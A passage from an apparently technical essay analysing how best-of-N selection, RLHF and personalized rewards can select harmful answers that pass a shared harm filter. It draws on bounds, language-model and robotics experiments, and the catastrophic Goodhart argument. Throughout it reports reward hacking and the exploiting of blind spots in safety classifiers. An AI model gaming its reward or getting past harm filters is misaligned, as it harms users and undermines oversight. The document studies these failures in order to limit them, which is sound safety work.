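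Average accuracy does not determine which case applies. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with only two possible answers. The harmful one has probability $\varepsilon$, and the harm model accepts it. The reward overrates it by just enough to rank it above the safe one. That margin can be arbitrarily small because best-of-N uses only the ranking. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the average errors of both models go to zero, yet hacking still has probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about 3,000 draws make hacking 95% likely.

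These bounds depend on the learned reward, whether or not it is right about the user. Wachi and colleagues also show that hacking becomes certain when the reward's errors follow a wider bell curve on harmful accepted answers than on safe ones, provided true rewards stay within a limited range. But Ben's reward makes no such error, since he really would like the letter, and a more accurate personal reward would still select it.

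### Two rewards on the same answers

Wachi and colleagues first tested the mechanism in a simulation. Each sampled answer is safe and accepted with probability 0.39, harmful but accepted with probability 0.01, and rejected otherwise. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2. The learned reward adds random error to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for harmful ones.

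The hacking rate rose from 0.023 at $N=1$ to 0.9996 at $N=8{,}192$, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Among 8,192 draws, there should be about 3,200 safe accepted answers and 82 harmful ones. The best safe answer will have a learned reward of about 1.5, and the best harmful one about 2.6, because the errors for harmful answers are five times as wide. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error, hacking disappeared by $N=32$. With an intermediate error of 0.6 for the harmful group, the hacking rate at 8,192 draws was 0.697. Choosing at random among accepted answers kept the hacking rate near its starting value at every $N$.

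They then ran the procedure on a language model, using 714 test prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 served as the filter and accepted an answer if it put the probability that the answer was safe at 95% or higher. The HarmBench classifier's labels were treated as the truth, so a hacked answer is one that Llama Guard accepted and HarmBench classed as harmful. They ranked the accepted answers with the Beaver reward model, which Dai and colleagues trained on helpfulness, and then again with a newer model, Skywork.

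| | $N=1$ | $N=256$, Beaver | $N=256$, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only harmful answers passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A harmful answer outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The rates leave out prompts for which nothing passed, and rounding accounts for the small gaps in the sums. The lower two rows split the hacking rate by cause. In the first case, the filter lets through only harmful answers, so the result is harmful however the answer is chosen. More draws make this rarer, since a safe answer usually turns up eventually. In the second, a safe answer also passes, but a harmful one has a higher reward. Only this part depends on the reward. With a single draw there is nothing to choose between, so the first cause accounts for the whole 9.1%.

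The two reward models ranked the same answers and the filter's decisions were identical, so only the choice of reward determined whether drawing 256 answers was more or less dangerous than drawing one. Among accepted answers, Beaver disproportionately gave its highest scores to harmful ones, while Skywork gave its highest scores to safe ones. Wachi and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that Dai and colleagues had their crowdworkers rank helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so Beaver may reward an answer for complying with a harmful request. A personal reward built from a user's likes could behave either way, depending on its training comparisons.

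With ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward, hacking rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors are about 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so the increase alone is weak evidence. The causes changed much more clearly. The share of prompts on which only harmful answers passed fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while the share on which a harmful answer won the comparison rose from zero to 13.8%. The procedure also answers more often with more draws. ShieldGemma rejected every draw on 14.2% of prompts at $N=1$ and on only 1.3% at $N=256$. If prompts with no answer count as safe, hacking rose from roughly 10% to 15% of all prompts.

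The HarmBench classifier's labels are the weakest part of this evidence. When Eiras and colleagues restyled answers, one change of style tripled the share of harmful answers that the classifier missed. If a reward favors a certain style, the measured hacking rate can change because the classifier becomes less accurate, even if the true rate doesn't. Neither reward was personal. The prompts were also all requests for harmful content, and ordinary questions like Ben's about his medication may produce far fewer harmful answers to begin with.

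A robotics experiment avoids the problem of an uncertain judge by checking choices against an accurate simulator. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that draws $N$ candidate actions from a fixed policy. A verifier predicts what each action would do and scores it for progress and safety. The check was possible because the researchers introduced the verifier's errors themselves. They separate two kinds of unsafe choice. In the first, the verifier predicts a violation but the progress score outweighs it, which can happen even with a perfect verifier because it comes from the weighting. In the second, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

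To isolate the wrong predictions, they discarded every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest, which is the robotic equivalent of a hard filter. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the number of unsafe actions selected rose from 95 at $N=5$ to 161 at $N=75$. The count leaves out situations in which no candidate passed the filter, so some of the rise may come from situations in which none of the first five did. With a weighted score instead of the filter, the number of wrongly predicted choices also rose, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 for two other kinds of error.

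Search still reduced violations overall. Across all 60 tasks, using the weighted score, violations occurred in 10.3% of episodes without selection and 9.1% with the flawed verifiers at $N=75$. An accurate verifier reduced them to 4.5%, so the errors prevented most of the possible reduction. In a group of tasks that Khattar and colleagues picked because they showed a strong effect, violations rose from 10% at $N=30$ to 18% at $N=75$.

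### Limiting the distance from the reference model

If heavy selection amplifies a small contamination, a natural remedy is to select less. Let $\pi_A$ be the reference model's distribution after removing the answers that the harm model rejects, and let $\kappa$ be the contamination, the share of harmful answers in it. Wachi and colleagues measure how far a policy $\pi$ concentrates on some of the accepted answers by a coverage coefficient:

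$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_A(y)} = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_A)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows quickly when $\pi$ makes some answers many times more likely. For any policy that returns only accepted answers,

$$\big|P_\pi(\text{harmful}) - \kappa\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

For the proof, let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_A(y)$ be the factor by which the policy raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Under $\pi_A$, $w$ has mean 1 and variance $C-1$. The change in the harmful share is the covariance between $w$ and the indicator of harm, which is at most the product of their standard deviations by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

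With a contamination of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient $C$ of 5, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.0099} \approx 0.20$, so the harmful share can reach about 0.21. The bound is tight for policies in general, because a policy can reach it by multiplying every harmful answer's probability by about 21 and scaling down the safe ones. To guarantee that the share at most doubles, to 0.02, $C$ must stay below about 1.01, which leaves almost no room for optimization.

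For best-of-$N$ with no ties among the $N$ accepted draws, the coefficient is $C = N^2/(2N-1)$, which is roughly $N/2$. A coefficient of 5 thus corresponds to choosing among nine or ten accepted answers. At $N=256$ the coefficient is about 128, so for a contamination of 0.01 the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

Wachi and colleagues therefore propose a sampler that keeps $C$ fixed as $N$ grows. It clips the learned rewards to a set range, then draws an accepted answer at random, with weights that rise linearly with the clipped reward above a cutoff. $C$ is at most 1 plus the ratio of the range's width to a parameter that sets how steep the weighting is. In the simulation, with a range of width 4 and a parameter of 1, hacking stayed between 0.015 and 0.024 at every $N$, far below the bound of 0.34 for the simulation's contamination of 0.025. With a parameter of 0.02, the sampler came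 close to best-of-N, and 15% of the selected answers at $N=8{,}192$ were harmful.

On the language model's answers, the sampler stayed closer to the contamination rate than best-of-N did when Beaver was the reward. With Skywork it did worse, with a hacking rate of 8.7% at $N=256$ against 6.8% for plain best-of-N. Limiting concentration keeps the hacking rate closer to the starting rate of 9.1%, which helps when the reward prefers harmful answers and hurts when it prefers safe ones. A developer would need to know which kind of reward a given user has to choose between the two methods.

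Khattar and colleagues tried a similar softening, in which a candidate's chance of selection rises exponentially with its score. At $N=75$, the best settings reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of episodes for one kind of verifier error, from 9.5% to 7.2% for another, and from 9.8% to 8.2% for noise in object positions. The best setting was different for each error. Very soft selection lost most of the improvement in safe task completion.

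The coverage bound does not reduce the contamination $\kappa$. If $C = 1$, the policy is the filtered reference model, and exactly a fraction $\kappa$ of its answers are harmful. Wachi and colleagues also bound $\kappa$ by the harm model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers, divided by the product of the squared acceptance threshold and the fraction of answers accepted. Only a better harm model or a stricter threshold can reduce $\kappa$.

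### What a KL penalty guarantees

Developers more often limit the KL divergence, through the penalty in the RLHF objective. It also restricts how common harmful answers can become, but loosely. If the reference model produces some kind of answer with probability $\kappa$ and the adapted model produces it with probability $p$, then the divergence between the two models must be at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{\kappa} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\kappa}$$

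Solving for the largest $p$ that a given divergence allows produces these values:

| KL divergence | Largest share, starting from 1% | Largest share, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% |

Choosing the best of ten answers already gives a KL divergence of 1.4. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes training against automatic checkers, states that a KL bound implies a small probability of hacking only when both the bound and the reference model's own hacking probability are small.

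The average score is harder to control than the frequency of an event. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The reward has a heavy tail under the reference model if the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. In that case, the paper proves that policies can reach any average reward, however high, while keeping their KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as one likes.

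To construct such a policy, one takes a high level $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving the model otherwise almost unchanged. Rare outputs with scores of at least $t$ then add about $c$ to the average. For small probabilities the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

Take $c=1$ and $t=1{,}000$. If $U$ has a heavy tail, with $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$, the policy raises the probability that $U>t$ from one in a billion to one in a thousand, at a divergence of about 0.013. If $U$ instead has a light tail, with $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain of about one point requires a divergence of about 1. As $t$ increases, the required divergence shrinks further in the heavy-tailed case but stays about 1 in the light-tailed case.

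Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this result, in which the learned reward is enormous but the true value is no better than the reference model's. They prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead makes the true value grow without limit.

In the heavy-tailed example, the coverage coefficient $C$ is about $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-9} = 1{,}000$, although the KL divergence is only 0.013, because $C$ squares the probability ratio while KL takes its logarithm. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports consistent results from experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under KL control, the gold reward first rose with the learned reward and then fell. The gold reward tracked the learned reward more closely under a penalty based on higher-order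 Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and the logarithm of $C$ at order 2.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Scores from Starling 7B on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did those from a 1.4-billion-parameter model on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained only about 0.026 points, too little to make the exploit worthwhile. These models were small by current standards, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

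Kwa and colleagues raise other doubts about their own result. A policy with a tiny divergence and a huge reward is one of many with high scores, and training might not find it. The favorable theorem for light tails assumes that error is independent of true value, which they think is false for real reward models. They suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization anyway. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have nonzero errors, which vary more widely than the true values do. Selecting for a very high learned reward then returns mediocre answers, although the errors and the true values both have light tails.

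In a filtered system, the joint tails determine the outcome even without independence, and a developer with truth labels could estimate them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* therefore overstates the problem in concluding that we can predict almost nothing about what optimization will do without independence. But the point is a fair criticism of predictions based on the reward's tail alone.

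KL penalties help in practice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary only when the reward model was trained to score low where it was uncertain.

The direct pressure would matter if harm models had heavy tails, but nobody seems to have tested them for this. If a harm model gives a few strange answers scores of −1,000, a language model can meet a limit of zero on its average harm score while nearly all its answers score above zero. For example, 0.2% of its answers at −1,000 would offset the rest at +2. This is an inference from the theorem and the averaging effect that Peng and colleagues describe. Counting only harm scores above zero prevents this offsetting. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart,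 though clipping can distort a reward whose extreme values are real.

### Searching by training

Best-of-N can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $N$, because the answer has to appear among the draws. If the reference model writes a certain kind of harmful letter once in a million answers, best-of-256 returns one at most once in about 4,000 prompts. Best-of-N therefore almost never finds blind spots that the reference model rarely samples from.

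Training can go much further. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to normalization, so with $\beta = 0.5$ a seven-point reward advantage raises an answer's relative probability by a factor of about 1.2 million. Each update also changes the distribution of later answers, so the harm model scores text increasingly unlike the text it learned from. The theorems of Wachi and colleagues cover neither effect, since they require independent draws from a fixed model and a fixed filter that acts once. Wachi and colleagues expect that methods that repeatedly steer generation toward high scores may amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they have not proved or measured this.

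## What changes when there are many different rewards?

The Beaver and Skywork rewards that Wachi and colleagues compared can represent two users who share one filter. At 256 draws, one user's hacking rate is 13.4% and the other's is 6.8%. If half of all users have each reward, the average rate is 10.1%, however many users there are. More users can still increase the risk for the worst-off user and the number of the harm model's blind spots that are exposed.

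Let $H_u$ be the share of user $u$'s answers that the harm model accepts although they are harmful. For $M$ users, the average harm, the worst-off user's harm and the number of blind spots found are

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u=1}^{M} H_u, \qquad H_{\max} = \max_u H_u, \qquad D_M = \text{blind spots that at least one user's model reaches}$$

where a model reaches a blind spot if it regularly returns answers from it. New users from the same population have the same expected $H_u$ as existing ones, so the expected average doesn't change. $H_{\max}$ and $D_M$ can only stay the same or grow when a user joins, provided that the new user's data doesn't alter the harm model or anyone else's reward, as pooled training data would.

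Replacing a common reward with personal ones can raise or lower average safety. The even mix of Beaver and Skywork users is safer on average than giving everyone Beaver, but more dangerous than giving everyone Skywork.

### Fifty blind spots

Suppose a harm model has 50 blind spots. Each user's reward has a 1% chance of favoring one of them, every blind spot is equally likely, and users' rewards are independent. Optimization is strong enough that a user whose reward favors a blind spot ends up there. These numbers are invented. A given user then reaches a given blind spot with probability $0.01/50 = 0.0002$, and the expected number that $M$ users find is

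$$\mathbb{E}[D_M] = 50\,\big[1-(1-0.0002)^M\big]$$

| Users | Exposed users, on average | Chance that at least one is exposed | Blind spots found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 43 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50 |

The exposed share is 1% in every row. A single reward for everybody would also expose 1% of people on average, but it would expose either nobody (with probability 99%) or everybody. A thousand personal rewards would almost certainly expose about ten people.

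Rare exposures are also hard to notice. With 10,000 users, each blind spot affects two people on average, so each would draw few complaints. A developer who audited 1,000 of the 10,000 models would expect to find 9 of the 43 blind spots that users were reaching.

Users discover blind spots fastest when all are equally likely to be found, for a given total chance of exposure. If ten of the blind spots accounted for 90% of that chance, 1,000 users would find about 7 and 10,000 would find about 19, and most of the rare ones would remain hidden.

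Users' tastes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 users fall into 200 groups, and everyone in a group has the same reward. For counting blind spots there are then only 200 users, who find about two. The expected share of exposed users is still 1%, but exposure now comes in blocks of 50 people. In less extreme cases, survey statistics offers a rough correction, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to panels of automatic judges. If $M$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

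$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.01$, 10,000 users would count as 99. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it gives only an order of magnitude for the number of blind spots found.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that each score one aspect of an answer and are added up into a single reward. They found that correlation between these components strongly affects the point at which further optimization starts to hurt, and they proposed constraints that stop training from pushing any component past its useful range. Because the components all steer one model, while personal rewards steer separate ones, the result is little help in estimating how many blind spots a population finds. It is relevant, though, to each personal reward that a developer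 builds from common components.

### When the largest error grows slowly

Many different rewards can expose more of the harm model's blind spots without exposing much worse ones. Let $e(x,y)$ be the amount by which the harm model underestimates an answer's harm, in points on the model's scale, with an average of zero over the reference model's answers. The errors are sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $v$ if their tails are at least as light as those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, so that $P(e>t) \le \exp(-t^2/2v)$.

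Afrin and Shihab use this condition to bound how far a judge overrates the best of $K$ answers to one prompt. The same argument extends to many users. If $M$ users each draw $K$ answers from the same reference model, the probability that any of the $MK$ errors exceeds $t$ is at most $MK\exp(-t^2/2v)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{u,k}\, e \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\ln(MK/\delta)}$$

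The bound doesn't require the draws to be independent, and it doesn't depend on the users' rewards. With $K=256$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is $4.1\sqrt{v}$ for one user and $6.7\sqrt{v}$ for a million, about 1.6 times as large.

A developer could compensate for that growth with a stricter threshold. If $v = 0.25$, which corresponds to a typical error of half a point, rejecting every answer that scores above −2.1 covers one user, and rejecting everything above −3.3 covers a million. But the stricter threshold also rejects Ana's safe two-line reply, which scores −3 and would pass the threshold for one user.

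The bound depends strongly on the tail of the error distribution. If the errors instead followed $P(e>t) = t^{-3}$, the bound would grow by a factor of 100 between one user and a million. Afrin and Shihab note that $\sqrt{\log K}$ is the true growth rate for independent normal errors, so the light-tailed bound isn't too pessimistic in that case. But it limits only the size of the largest error, so users can still find many different errors of moderate size, as they do in the table of blind spots.

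The bound stops applying once a developer trains each user's model away from the reference, because the answers then come from a different distribution than the one on which the errors had mean zero and variance proxy $v$. Afrin and Shihab have a version for searches that react to earlier scores, but it requires the errors to stay centered and light-tailed given the search history. Training toward a blind spot breaks this condition. Once Ben's model writes mostly long, sympathetic letters, the harm model's errors on his answers are no longer centered on zero.

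If no user's training has raised any answer's probability by more than a factor of $W$, replacing $MK$ with $MKW$ inside the logarithm repairs the formula. For a million users and $W$ = 1.2 million, the factor that a seven-point reward advantage produces at $\beta = 0.5$, the bound is $8.5\sqrt{v}$, which still looks mild. However, the bound now relies on the tail staying light for answers with a probability of about $10^{-16}$ under the reference model, which no labeled sample could check.

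### Limits that hold for every user at once

The reward doesn't appear in Wachi and colleagues' coverage bound, so limiting the coverage coefficient $C$ caps the worst-off user's harm at the same level regardless of the number of users. Best-of-$N$ has a simpler cap that also holds for any reward. The harmful share can't exceed $1-(1-\kappa)^N$, the chance that $N$ accepted draws include a harmful answer. At a contamination $\kappa$ of 1%, this is 3.9% for four accepted draws and 92% for 256.

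Limiting the coverage coefficient $C$ reduces personalization, mostly for people with unusual tastes. In the invented test of 10,000 answers to health questions, 98 of the 9,408 accepted answers were long and sympathetic, or one in 96. A model that writes only these long answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a coverage coefficient of 96. One that writes only short answers has a coefficient of 1.01. If the developer limits $C$ to 5, Ana gets short answers every time and Ben gets long ones about 21% of the time. About 8% of Ben's answers are then harmful, compared with 39% if he gets long ones every time.

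### Collecting data for rewards that nobody has named yet

A developer who doesn't know future users' tastes might try to collect harm labels that would serve any reward. Reinforcement learning theory has studied a similar problem under the name reward-free exploration. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that explores an environment without any reward. Afterwards it receives an arbitrary reward and has to work out near-optimal behavior from the data it already has. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, they compare the number of episodes that the agent needs, up to logarithmic factors:

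| | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any number of rewards, named later | $S^2A\,\mathrm{poly}(H)/\epsilon^2$ |

Serving every possible reward thus multiplies the dependence on $S$ by another factor of $S$. The algorithm first learns to reach every state that some behavior can reach often enough to matter. It then collects data such that no behavior takes any given action in any of these states more than $2SAH$ times as often as that action occurs there in the data. Labels from the reference model come with no comparable guarantee. In the health test, long answers make up 1% of the labeled data but all of Ben's output, a ratio of 100, and stronger training could produce far larger ratios.

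The number of rewards matters less than who chooses them and when. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough for a fixed list of rewards, even one whose length is polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. Up to logarithmic factors, a single known reward needs the same number in their setting. The extra factor of $S$ is needed only when the rewards are arbitrary, including those an adversary picks to exploit gaps in the data. Most users' tastes are presumably unrelated to which answers a developer labeled, so they are closer to the fixed list.

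*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a safety limit to reward-free exploration. The agent starts from a baseline behavior known to be safe and stays within a cost limit while it explores. When it later receives a new reward, cost function and limit, it maximizes the reward while keeping the estimated cost, plus an allowance for uncertainty, below the new limit. The guarantee covers every later reward, and the method needs hardly any more data than exploration without a safety limit.

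This guarantee doesn't directly apply to personalized language models, because the unknown is different. Huang and colleagues' agent is given the cost function and has to learn how the environment responds to its actions. A language model's developer already knows how the environment responds, since writing a word adds it to the text, but has to learn the cost function, which here measures harm. Jin and colleagues remark that data covering every important state are also enough to learn a reward that the agent observes as it explores. By analogy, human labels on a set of answers with similarly broad coverage would be enough to learn harm.

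These theorems treat every state separately, which makes the coverage they require unattainable for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, and for each one, some model could write it with certainty, so none can be ignored. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) removes the dependence on the number of states by assuming that both the environment and the reward are linear in a known set of features. When only the optimal value function is linear, the required data can grow exponentially. Learning harm from a modest number of labels would similarly require features in which harm is simple, and none of these results shows that such features exist.

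*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, lists safety auditing among the uses of reward-free exploration. In its example, a regulator collects data and then evaluates one deployed system under several safety criteria. Personalization is the reverse case, with many systems and one safety criterion.

### Using the same test many times

A shared harm model also resembles a fixed test that many people use. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how much data an analyst needs to estimate $m$ averages within a tolerance $\tau$. If the analyst chooses all the averages beforehand, about $(\log m)/\tau^2$ data points suffice. If each choice may depend on earlier results, the analyst can overfit the sample, and reporting plain sample averages requires data in proportion to $m$. Adding random noise to each reported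 average reduces this to roughly $\sqrt{m}$. Going from a thousand averages to a million doubles $\log m$ but multiplies $\sqrt{m}$ by about 32.

If each personalized model counts as a question to the harm model's data, the number of users would matter most if one user's results influenced the next user's model, which doesn't happen when the models are trained separately. Training against a harm penalty does adapt to the harm model's scores at every step, but Dwork and colleagues also show that $r$ rounds of adaptation need only about $r\log m/\tau^2$ data points. By this analogy, the length of training would set $r$, and the number of users would matter only through $\log m$. A developer who repeatedly adjusted common reward components after checking each batch of users on one safety test would add further rounds. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives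 an algorithm for validating many such choices on one held-out set without overfitting it.

People who weight common components differently can also have different best models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a leaderboard that reports the best score so far under whatever weighting of several criteria a user requests. If three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two tasks, the first is best for a user who cares only about the first task, the second for one who weights both equally, and the third for one who cares only about the second task. A new model changes the leaderboard if it beats the record under any weighting, so far more models can change it than if there were only one weighting. Each change reveals something about the hidden test.

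Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test needs about $\log k$ examples for $k$ submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times $\log k$, the test needs about $\sqrt{k}$ examples. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14, so relatively few criteria can be enough to cause this change. By analogy, a fixed test should be more reliable for rewards that weight a few common directions, as in *LoRe*, than for rewards with many independent directions.

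They also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks by combining existing models and using leaderboard feedback to choose a final combination. When the leaderboard showed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the final combination ranked first on the reused test but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard gave feedback only on new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

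Ordinary reuse of test data has caused less overfitting than the theory allows. Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle's data-analysis competitions as clear evidence of overfitting. But a later study of more than a hundred of them, summarized in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), compared public rankings with rankings on a separate test set and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

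More basically, the analogy fails because adaptive data analysis assumes that the sample and all future cases come from one unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, more data always help, and noise in the answers keeps an analyst from fitting chance features of the sample. Personalization changes the distribution, so a harm model can fail on Ben's letters without any overfitting. Evidence from image recognition suggests that this can be the larger problem. When researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two famous benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of these drops to a shift in the data rather than to overuse of the old tests.

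### The case that variety is harmless

There is a good argument that many personal rewards are safer than one common reward. People who prefer short answers, formal language or bullet points have no reason to prefer harmful answers over safe ones. If most personal preferences are like these, which is plausible but unmeasured here, personal rewards will rarely favor answers in the harm model's blind spots for their harmful content.

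Each user's optimization may also be mild. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement learning for every user computationally infeasible at scale and consider best-of-N too slow for personalized text. They tested reward-guided decoding, which leaves the model unchanged and uses the personal reward to adjust its choice of each next word. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, they advise putting some of the user's past choices into the prompt instead, which worked better than any of the reward methods and doesn't optimize a personal reward.

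A common reward is different because the developer pays to optimize for it once and spreads the cost over all users. Suppose 1% of candidate answers were harmful, and the developer selected among 256 answers with the common reward but only four with each personal one. Then at most 92% of the answers selected with the common reward would be harmful, compared with at most 3.9% for each personal reward. How close the common reward came to its cap would depend on how it ranked the harmful answers. Still, a million mildly personalized models could easily do less harm than one heavily optimized model, both on average and to the worst-off user.

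The argument about style is the weaker half of this case. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, three of four safety classifiers missed more harm when only the style changed, so a reward unrelated to harm can still lead a model to answers that the harm model misjudges.

Rewards fitted to a few examples are also noisy, whatever the user's real taste. Rezk and colleagues tested seven personalization methods on new users from PRISM, who had 14.5 recorded preferences each on average. On the full test set, the personal rewards predicted between 49% and 63% of choices correctly, while a single reward fitted to everybody predicted 64.5%. If a fitted weight's error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a weight learned from 14.5 preferences is about 43 times as noisy as one learned from the training users' 27,000. This difference in noise is smaller for methods that share components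 between users.

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, an error in the weights changes an answer's score in proportion to its features, so answers with extreme features get the largest errors. If harmful accepted answers tend to be unusual, the errors in their rewards will be more widely spread than those for safe answers. Wachi and colleagues' simulated hacking rate approached 100% under this condition. The errors also differ between people, so two users with identical tastes get different fitted rewards, and the 200 taste groups in the earlier example would produce more than 200 search directions. Both points are inferences from the form of the reward, and Rezk and colleagues did not measure harm.

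Their results on quality partly support the other side. They used each reward model to compare the text it had guided with the unguided model's text. The common reward model scored its guided text higher 99.9% of the time, although that text was hardly closer to what users had written, which is a sign of overoptimization. The personal reward models scored theirs higher between 48% and 97% of the time, so for most of them, guidance had exploited the reward model's errors less.

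Noise also does little damage without strong optimization. With best-of-four selection, the cap of 3.9% holds however bad the personal reward is, but the reward does affect who receives the harmful answers. A user whose reward always ranks a certain kind of harmful answer first gets it up to four times as often as it occurs among the accepted answers, while a user whose reward always ranks it last almost never gets it. The case for harmlessness therefore depends on per-user training staying expensive. If a developer could afford to train a separate model for each person, this cap would no longer apply, and the noise in each reward could do far more damage.

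## What happens in experiments that optimize for individual people?

Lin and Brown trained simulated robots with different goals against the same learned safety score, while a simulator counted how often the robots actually broke the safety rules. Violations almost disappeared, which favors a shared harm model. The experiment was a baseline for their own method, and nobody seems to have repeated it with personal rewards for text.

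### One safety score for several goals

Lin and Brown used six simulated environments. Each has several goals, such as different target locations or preferred speeds, and one set of safety rules that applies to every goal, such as a speed limit or a forbidden area. They compared recorded behaviors using only the safety rules and fitted a reward $\hat r_{\text{safe}}$ to the comparisons, much as a developer fits a harm model to pooled judgments. For each goal, they then trained an agent to maximize $r_{\text{goal}} + \hat r_{\text{safe}}$.

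The simulator's count of violations is scaled so that agents trained on the goal alone score 1. Adding the learned safety score lowered the average to 0.01, the same as training with the true safety rules, and the worst environment reached 0.024. The learned score also lowered performance on the goals, by about as much as the true rules did. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and agents trained with the true safety rules score 1, agents trained on the goal alone averaged 1.46 and those with the learned score averaged 1.04.

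The training data probably explain much of this success. For every goal, Lin and Brown first trained one agent that ignored the safety rules and another that followed them, and they drew the comparisons from both agents' recordings, so the safety score was trained on the unsafe behavior that each goal encourages. By contrast, a harm model trained on the reference model's answers has very few letters like Ben's in its training data. The experiment shows that one learned safety score can constrain several rewards when its training data cover the behavior those rewards encourage.

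The comparisons also came from the true safety rules, without human disagreement. Lin and Brown tested how errors affect their main method, which learns a set of safe behaviors from the crowd's comparisons and combines them to reach new goals. When they flipped some labels at random, violations increased while performance on the goals hardly changed, so a developer who only watched user satisfaction would not have noticed. Increasing the number of people who supply comparisons made performance only modestly worse. This doesn't test the effect of adding users to a fixed harm model, because these people contribute training data and don't each get an agent.

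The weight on the learned score also mattered. In another baseline, Lin and Brown fitted one reward to everyone's mixed comparisons, so it contained both the safety rules and the majority's tastes. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward and 0.9 on the goal, the agents broke the safety rules substantially on many goals. With the weights reversed, they were safe on every goal but did well only on those the majority shared. In the language-style task, where an agent chooses between two prepared answers to a single question, a weight of 0.25 on the learned reward reduced the harm cost only from 0.24 with the goal alone to 0.22. Lin and Brown's own method brought the cost to zero, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the goal alone.

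### Personal rewards that stop penalizing unsafe answers

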